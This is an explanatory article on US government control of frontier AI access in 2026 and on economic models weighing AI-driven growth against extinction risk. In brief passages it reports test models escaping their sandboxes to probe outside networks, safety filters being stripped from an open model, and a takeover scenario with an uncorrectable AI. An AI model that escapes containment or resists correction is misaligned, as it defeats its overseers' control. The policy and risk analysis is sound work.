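# Government Control of Access to Frontier AI: Extinction Risk Against Economic Gain

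## What it means for a government to control access

Government control of access to frontier AI means that a state, and not only the company that built a model, decides who may use the most capable systems, from what date and under which safeguards. Until June 2026, American developers made these decisions themselves. That month the United States government intervened, first over models from Anthropic and then over one from OpenAI. Supporters of such control hope that it makes a catastrophe, including human extinction, less likely. Critics point to lost growth and revenue, and to medical advances that are delayed or never made.

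A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A program that only designs toxic molecules is not a frontier model, however dangerous it may be. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that brought the term into policy debate, included danger in their definition: a highly capable model that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They chose "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They also admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a cruder test, requiring reports on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in a shorter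 article on the same proposal, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Economic models that weigh AI's benefits against this risk count only extinction. Officials are mostly concerned with smaller disasters, such as the cyberattacks that the American order of June 2026 deals with. A policy can succeed against cyberattacks while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction.

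Access control is a government decision about who outside the developer may use a model, when, and with which safeguards. It does not cover the developer's own use of the model, and much of what happens to a model happens before any outsider can use it.

### Training, internal use, release and weights

A developer trains a model by using very large amounts of computing power to set its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. The developer's own staff then use the model for research, coding and tests. Outsiders may get access later through a chat window or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. A government can try to control training, internal use, outside access or publication of the weights, and controlling one leaves the others mostly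 free.

Rules on training do not necessarily control who can use a model. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban "superintelligence", defined as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a ban would stop companies from building models above that line but leave any model below it on sale to anybody. Biden's reporting rule had a similar gap. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that if a report had revealed a dangerous model about to go on the market without safeguards, it was unclear what the Commerce Department could have done about it.

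Rules about customers don't cover a developer's internal use of its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists, among the industry's safety lapses, test models that got out of their sandboxes (the sealed computing environments in which developers try them) and probed outside networks, which required no customer account. Similarly, a law that forced developers to seal those environments properly would not determine who may buy the model afterwards.

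In late June 2026, the US government restricted the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to limit the new model to a small group of vetted partners, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. The reported terms did not stop OpenAI's own researchers from working with the model or training its successor.

A ban on publishing weights leaves the hosted service open. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets without needing the weights, using a commercially available model and some custom software around it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this account from Anthropic. Once weights are public, however, no later decision about access can reach the copies. Meta offered its LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, but within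 a week users had posted the weights on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Built-in safeguards do not help much after such a release. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which less than $200 of technical resources was enough to remove the safety filters from one of Meta's open models.

### The instruments, from mildest to strongest

Voluntary testing before release is among the mildest forms of control. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, a developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are "covered". Developers can decline to take part, so the order does not ban any release, and section 3(c) states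 that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The value of such testing depends on who does it and how, and outsiders can judge very little of either. The administration completed the details in August but had not released them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the unknowns. The Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can require access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it under powers set out in a public statute.

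Under tiered access, some customers get a model before others. Companies introduced the practice themselves. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its Mythos model first to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in their own software. With GPT-5.6, the choice of customers moved to the US government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Altman publicly accepted the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the same shift from company to government control in July, although a White House official denied that the White House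 gives approvals.

Decisions in a tiered system depend more on evidence about the customer, meaning who they are and why they want access, than on evidence about the model. RUSI asks what published criteria determine the tiers and what recourse a rejected customer has, and neither question has a public answer in the American case. The decisions are easy to reverse, though, because the weights never leave the developer's servers and the company only has to open or close an account.

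Export licences sort users by nationality and destination. The Commerce Department decides, on national-security grounds, and it can move very fast: its letter of June 12, 2026 told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, the company's own foreign staff included, over a disputed way round the safeguards. The department lifted that order after 18 days, by the dates in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

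Other export controls have lasted much longer. In the early 1990s the government listed strong encryption as a munition, which meant that Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before he could publish his encryption program online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions, and regulators loosened the rules again a few years later, before an appeals court could give a final ruling. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) notes that Washington is moving in the opposite direction on AI, tightening controls that began loose.

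Under approval before release, a company cannot release a model until a regulator allows it, as with a new medicine. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek propose a "safety case", in which the company must show that the model poses no unacceptable risk and the regulator probes the evidence. They reject requiring the regulator to prove a model unsafe, because the company knows far more about it. The regulator can later withdraw a licence, as financial supervisors do with banks, and the company must then stop offering the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a variant in which statutes cover large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. Such rules could cover a company's training runs and internal use of its models, which a release licence does not.

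A court-ordered suspension comes later in a model's life, once somebody has found a danger. In the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026, independent evaluators would report the danger, the Commerce Department would take the case to a federal judge in Washington, and only the judge could order a halt. The evidence would have to show that the harm was imminent and large. The company gets a hearing, and a judge can also lift an order. Other bills give the power to officials instead. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one that gives it to the Department of Homeland Security, and the House's FRONTIER Act gives it to the commerce secretary.

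State ownership is the strongest instrument. It can take the form of a minority stake, a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, or the purchase of the whole company. A government with a controlling stake can act without a finding of danger or an AI statute. It can set the terms of training, internal use and release, while no milder instrument covers all three by itself. The United States took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have viewed stakes in AI companies favorably. A government can sell its shares, but a sale takes longer than lifting an order.

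### From a licensing proposal to control by degrees

The case for a licence goes back to the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They argued that ordinary rules about how AI is used would miss the worst risks, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. Determined people can get round safeguards. Capabilities also spread through publication or theft, or when a rival reproduces the result within a year or two. The group therefore proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, which could go as far as requiring a licence.

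It distinguished a deployment licence, which would govern wide release, from a development licence, which would apply earlier. The earlier licence was proposed because thieves can take a model before release, companies use models internally long before they sell them, and some models may never go on sale. There were precedents for licensing at this stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

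The paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It treated licensing as justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could overburden developers of 2023 models. It also warned that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that a regulator without enough expertise may end up serving the industry it oversees.

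Other researchers tried to predict what the US government would actually do. One popular prediction was a new Manhattan Project, with the leading laboratories merged under state ownership. Some governance researchers instead forecast "soft nationalization", in which the government leaves the companies in private hands and gradually takes control. They considered outright seizure implausible because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of the business, and American officials generally believe in private competition. They thought less drastic measures would be enough, such as liaison officers inside the laboratories, background checks on staff, limits on exports, and prior approval of important customers. The government would adopt these one after another as events alarmed it. They also predicted that it would not slow frontier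 development without an international agreement that included China.

Much of this forecast has held up. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Sixteen months later, his administration was approving OpenAI's customers. By June 26, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was describing the new system as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the framework is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. After June 12, no developer could think that threat was empty. The June restrictions also applied to finished models and not to training, as the forecast would suggest.

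The forecast is hard to refute, however, because almost any new rule counts as another lever. Most American industries are heavily regulated, but people don't call them nationalized. The forecast also describes what governments do under pressure, which isn't evidence that those actions make anyone safer.

Whether control of access is worth having depends on two questions that people often argue about as if they were one. The first is a value judgment about how many percentage points of extinction risk a restriction would have to remove to justify the growth, revenue and medical progress lost to it. The second is the factual question of whether a given restriction removes that many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 2 percent chance of extinction and that a quarter of that risk comes through outside customers. A perfect restriction on access would then remove half a percentage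 point, or less if the people it shuts out can turn to another model nearly as good. If the restriction must remove a full point to justify the losses, it isn't worth having, even for someone who fully accepts the 2 percent estimate.

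## When faster growth is worth a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford uses the standard language of growth economics to ask how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth (Jones 2023). *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Jones treats the growth and the danger as linked. An AI that can do the work of a million researchers could raise living standards by more than electricity did, but it is also the kind of AI most likely to escape human control.

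The decision-maker in his two economic models is a "social planner", the economist's name for a government that knows all the numbers and wants only to maximize total welfare. No real government is like that, but the planner is useful because it separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts.

### How long to leave the AI running

In the simpler model, the planner chooses T, the number of years to use a powerful AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, so T years of use multiply consumption by e^(gT). Each year of use also brings a chance of about δ that everybody dies, so humanity survives all T years with probability e^(-δT). To keep the mathematics simple, the growth and the risk both occur at the moment the planner picks T. If humanity survives, consumption stays at the higher level forever.

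Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and let death count as zero. With c₀ as today's consumption, the planner maximizes

e^(-δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. One more year of use raises consumption by a fraction g. That is worth g × u′(c) × c, where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from an extra dollar. The same year costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times everything a living person would have enjoyed. The planner goes on until the gain and the cost are equal. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule:

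v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones gets the American figure from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. This value is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

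The other side of the rule, g/δ, is the growth AI adds divided by the extinction risk it adds. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the ratio is 10. The planner then runs AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

How much richer that is depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v(c) rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2 the formula is v(c) = 7c - 1, where c is a multiple of today's American average. It reaches 10 when consumption is up by just 57 percent. These are the planner's choices when g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent:

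| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Jones said the one-in-three gamble in the top row surprised him, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

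If the annual extinction risk, δ, is 2 percent, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5. A year of American life is worth more than 5 times annual consumption per person, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the level of risk aversion, γ. At 10 percent growth, the planner uses the AI only if the risk is below 1.67 percent a year. For a planner with logarithmic utility, the best period of use shrinks from 40 years to zero as the annual risk rises from 1 percent to 1.67 percent.

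A mistake about δ can therefore greatly reduce expected welfare. According to the formula, if the true risk is 1 percent a year, using the AI for 40 years raises expected welfare by about 12 percent over never using it. If the planner believes the risk is 1 percent but it is actually 2 percent, the same 40 years of use lower expected welfare by about 25 percent. With γ = 2, the gain is 1.4 percent if the planner is right about the risk, and the loss is 3.1 percent if the risk is twice as high. Wrongly refusing the AI therefore sacrifices less welfare than wrongly using it, at least within this model and for an error of this size.

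### Why a ceiling on wellbeing matters so much

For γ above 1, Jones writes utility as

u(c) = ū - c^(1-γ)/(γ-1).

As consumption grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and utility approaches its upper limit, ū. He sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. The limit is then 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3, and the average American is already at 6. Infinite consumption would add a sixth to that person's wellbeing in the first case and a twelfth in the second, while extinction would take away all of it.

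Suppose extinction has a utility of 0. A planner whose current utility is 6 and whose maximum possible utility is 7 should never accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however rich the survivors become. Whether utility has a maximum depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption can justify any risk of extinction short of certainty.

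Most estimates of γ from people's economic behavior are above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use 1.5 as their realistic value and treat anything from 0.7 to 2 as reasonable. But such estimates come from decisions about money, and Growiec and Prettner admit that it isn't obvious how a person's wish for steady consumption relates to humanity's willingness to risk its existence. Even financial decisions imply conflicting values of γ. In a talk for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the economist Philip Trammell points out that people act as if γ is high when they choose safe bonds over stocks with much better returns, and as if it is low when they decide how much to save.

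That talk, Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, also argues that the ceiling can rise. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each additional horse adds less to wellbeing, and conclude that wellbeing has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. New kinds of goods have raised the limit. In Trammell's formula, the ceiling is proportional to the range of products that cannot easily replace one another, so a smartphone might raise it but a loaf of bread twice the usual size would not. According to the abstract of his later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), standard models "typically arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth".

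This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on γ = 2 to reject the gamble. If AI brought new goods that raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of up to 57 percent rather than 14 percent. The example is extreme because it assumes that the world without AI never gets those goods. Ordinary growth also produces new kinds of goods, so only those that AI brings sooner, or that nobody would otherwise invent, count as benefits of AI. Nobody has measured how much those goods would add.

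### Adopting AI once and for good

In Jones's richer model, consumption can grow over time and AI can change how long people live. The planner chooses once, either adopting AI permanently or never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at once.

Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's utility over time. Let N₀ be today's population, ρ the discount rate, b the birth rate and m the yearly death rate. With consumption growing at rate g and γ above 1, the sum comes to

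U(g,m) = N₀ū/(ρ-b+m) - [N₀c₀^(1-γ)/(γ-1)] × 1/(ρ-b+m+(γ-1)g).

The first term is what people would enjoy if they were at the ceiling from today. The second is what they miss because they are not there yet, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Adoption is worthwhile when (1-δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The risk cutoff, the highest one-time chance of extinction at which the planner still adopts, is therefore

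δ* = 1 - U(no AI)/U(AI).

Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which is a life expectancy of 100. The rate ρ - b is 1 percent. For γ = 2, welfare per person then works out at 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth, an improvement that justifies a 4.9 percent risk and no more. Jones reports these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
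|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

His table omits γ = 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. At that value, the formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for growth alone.

Infinite consumption adds little to utility when γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, the average American's utility is only one-seventh below its ceiling, and ordinary 2 percent growth would close half of that gap, after discounting. The planner would therefore accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1 percent in exchange for infinite consumption. With γ = 3, the gap is one-thirteenth and ordinary growth closes two-thirds of it, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 2.6 percent. With γ at 1 or below, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this last result unappealing and notes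 that a large literature in economics uses values above 1.

Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than higher consumption does. If AI halves mortality, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, the cutoff for acceptable risk at γ = 2 and 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, while extra years of life are not subject to the same diminishing returns. A person's chance of surviving T years is e^(-(δ+m)T), where δ is the extinction risk and m is the ordinary death rate. Only the sum of the two matters to that person, so a medical advance that lowers m can offset a rise in δ.

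Nearly all of the 29 percent cutoff comes from the reduction in mortality. If AI halved mortality but did nothing for growth, the formula would still give a cutoff of about 26 percent. So for anyone who accepts γ = 2, the economic case for taking a large risk with AI rests mostly on medical progress, and a restriction that slowed commerce but not medical research would give up much less than one that slowed both.

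The calculation makes the very generous assumption that mortality halves immediately and permanently for everyone. It also holds the birth rate fixed while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person. Jones addresses the concern about population growth with another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would risk up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for it. The result therefore depends on adding up wellbeing across more life-years, but doesn't require runaway population growth.

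harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, varied that part of the calculation. AI in these versions gives infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of that number, and 8 percent if it levels off more sharply. These are one blogger's calculations on arbitrary inputs, and the result depends partly on the units in which population enters the formula. They are still enough to show that the longevity result needs a theory of how to count people as well as a forecast about medicine.

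### Extinction that comes later

In Jones's second model extinction happens on the day of adoption or never. Growiec and Prettner add dangers that come later. They consider "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the road to disaster into four steps. Such AI arrives with probability p₁. If it does, it takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are then incompatible with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not "corrigible", meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they turn out to be wrong. The overall chance of doom is

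p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1-p₃)p₄.

Someone who assigns 50 percent to every step gets a total risk of 19 percent. Different beliefs can produce the same total, such as that takeover is unlikely but dangerous, or that it is nearly certain and probably safe. These beliefs also imply different economic prospects, because Growiec and Prettner assume that very fast growth requires a takeover. They argue that people will be the bottleneck as long as people make the important decisions.

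The main case assumes γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover against 1.75 percent without one. Under these assumptions, a planner should accept a chance of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent, and should accept certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, the same planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years.

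A disaster may also come 50 years after the takeover, because the AI cannot be corrected. If the immediate risk is negligible, the planner tolerates up to a 1.2 percent chance of this, about four times the limit for immediate extinction. The limit is higher because, with discounting at 3 percent a year, everything after year 50 makes up only about 22 percent of the total value of the future, so the planner has less to lose. If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption and has no upper limit, then for γ = 1.5 the planner refuses faster growth at practically any strength of the effect, since faster growth brings extinction closer.

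The two analyses agree completely on the role of γ. Growth can compensate for an enormous risk when γ is at or below 1, but quickly stops doing so above 1. Growiec and Prettner's limits are much lower than Jones's because of how they value life, not because of the extra scenarios. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and let that minimum fix the value of life, while Jones fixes it from what Americans pay for safety. Their published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six.

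That difference accounts for most of the gap. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's main case stays the same, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date moves from 196 years away to about 63. The low limits are weak evidence that a 1 percent risk is intolerable, because they depend on a value of life far above what people's choices reveal. Someone who thinks those choices undervalue humanity's survival may still accept that value. Growiec and Prettner also use their results to argue for much more spending on AI safety.

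### Which risk, compared with what?

Jones describes his annual risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". The second model calculates a cutoff instead of assuming a risk, but a decision still requires an estimate of the risk to compare with the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates that range from under 0.01 percent (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95 percent (AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

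Less extreme forecasts also lead to different decisions. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 percent, of which AI contributes about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord puts AI's contribution at about 10 points. With γ = 2 and growth as the only benefit, the cutoff is 4.9 percent, so a planner who trusts Metaculus adopts the AI and one who trusts Ord refuses. With γ = 3, both refuse. If AI halves mortality, both adopt. The model's input is the chance of extinction caused by adopting AI at one moment, which none of these forecasts quite measures, but they suggest that the decision depends heavily on a judgment nobody can yet check.

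The growth rate of 10 percent a year is also an assumption. It is five times the long-run American rate, and Jones chose it to be generous to AI. In the simpler model, if AI added only 3 percentage points of growth, an annual risk above half a percent would rule out using it. That model also overstates AI's contribution, because it assumes no growth when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added 2 percent background growth to the model. For γ just above 1, the optimal length of use fell from 37 years to 15, and in more risk-averse cases the planner no longer used the AI at all.

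The calculations treat a world without advanced AI as free of extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize this common assumption. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping growth leaves people exposed to it. Growth can reduce that danger by bringing technical solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to pay for more safety. They find that the risk-minimizing growth rate is usually above zero and may be high.

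Growiec and Prettner accept the logic but doubt that it justifies the risk from AI. If natural hazards were the only threat, humanity could expect to last hundreds of thousands of years or more. Nuclear and biological weapons shorten that by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude, and they think that transformative AI without guaranteed alignment would cut it to decades. AI might also make the older dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. If they are right, the risk that AI could remove is tiny compared with the risk it adds. But their estimate is disputed, and a reader who puts the AI risk at a fraction of a percent has much more reason to care about the dangers that would persist without AI.

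### Rich people, poor people and the average person

Both of Jones's models have a single kind of person, who consumes $40,000 a year. Real people consume different amounts, and the formula's result depends heavily on how much. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the average American would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes $20,000 would want to run it for more than 11 years, accepting an 11 percent chance of extinction. Someone who consumes more than about $63,000 would never want it switched on, because a year of life is already worth over ten years of consumption to them.

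An extra thousand dollars does far more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Jones told SIEPR. So he expects people in poor countries to be more willing to accept a risk of extinction if AI raises their living standards a lot.

The γ = 2 formula supports the claim that a family in a poor country would gain more from growth, but not that such a family would accept a given chance of death. Taken literally, the formula makes a year of life worth less than a year's consumption for anyone below about $11,400 a year, and worth nothing below about $5,700. The first result is already absurd, as Jones notes, because a person has to be alive to consume anything. The formula was fitted to American choices between money and safety, and it shouldn't be extended to most of the world's population.

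In the models, everyone also gets the same rise in consumption. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, most people would bear the full risk for a small share of the growth, and their cutoffs would be lower than the planner's. Growiec and Prettner make this point about their calculation, which leaves out concern for inequality.

Tolerance for risk also varies among people with the same income. Jones suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person, and Growiec and Prettner worry that a few company heads and political leaders with very little fear of extinction will choose for everybody. This gives a government some reason to take the decision away from developers, but it doesn't make that government representative of everyone affected. If the US government restricts a model worldwide, it imposes a rich country's caution on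 people who may need the growth more, and if it permits a dangerous one, people abroad who had no vote share the risk.

### Extinction as a sum of deaths

For Jones's planner, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two as equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

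Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give that intuition a formal basis. Suppose each person has a yearly chance m of dying individually and humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out. A purely selfish person discounts the future at about m + M and has no reason to care which happens. Someone who cares about a family line or a nation discounts at about m + M - b, where b is the birth rate. In a stable population, births offset individual deaths, so this rate is about M. Births can also make up for the deaths in an ordinary disaster, but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to have children.

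The longevity result changes if the planner cares about how well people live on average in each period, and not about how many there are. Ordinary mortality then drops out of the calculation, so halving it no longer raises the extinction risk the planner would accept. The 29 percent cutoff for γ = 2 falls back to about 5 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent. That is too low, since a person who lives to 200 instead of 100 has surely gained something. A planner who gives some weight to longer individual lives and some to the survival of the species would have a cutoff between the two figures, but economics can't determine where. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely become more impatient, which weakens their reason to pay to prevent it.

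In the richer model, the planner must also either adopt AI now and forever or reject it forever, and the risk is fixed. Jones says that delay may be the best choice if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime, and that his cutoffs would apply once the risk can fall no further. The American restrictions of June 2026 lasted for weeks, so a cutoff for giving up AI altogether is not enough to determine whether they were worthwhile.

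## What a reduction in risk is worth, with and without future people

To judge a temporary restriction, a government needs to put a dollar value on each percentage point of extinction risk that the restriction removes. American regulators already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. If only people alive today count, the same method applies to extinction, because extinction is one of the ways each of them could die.

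### The price of one percentage point

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from what people say they would pay for safety, or from how they behave. The main American evidence is the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

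Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a round $10 million for the value of a statistical life. At that value, an average American should be willing to give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year of GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum is so large because it buys a better chance at all the years a person has left. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

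This calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence. Surveys and wage studies usually deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger. The calculation assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid the larger risk, although no ordinary household could pay that much in one year.

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check whether such sums are realistic. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, and the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people and businesses cut back their activity to avoid it. Many AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at 0.3 percent or more, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, about nine times the output Americans gave up per person.

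The comparison is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. The 0.3 percent died despite the lost output, so we can't tell from these figures how much that loss reduced the risk. They do show that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when the danger is visible and close. An earlier model that Jones built with two colleagues found a much higher willingness to pay, 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that would kill 0.44 percent of the population.

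### How much to spend on safety

Knowing what a percentage point is worth doesn't settle how much to spend, because spending may not reduce the risk by much. Jones's 2025 model asks what share of its income a society should put into making AI safer. People spend for a period of about ten years, and at the end of it they either die out or live on. The best share s satisfies

s/(1-s) = η × δ × V.

The left side is the ratio of spending on safety to everything people consume. On the right, η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The other factors are δ, the risk of extinction, and V, the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. The average American consumed $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

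For a rough lower bound, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. This makes s about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP. The 1 percent risk is cautious compared with the results of a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

The full version of the model depends on a guess about how much spending can reduce the risk. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

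Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including a starting risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but was zero in 33 percent of the runs.

Zero is the right answer when the risk is low and mitigation is ineffective. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

ξ × T × W < 1.

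Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. Cutting either the money or the removable share to a fifth also brings the left side below 1.

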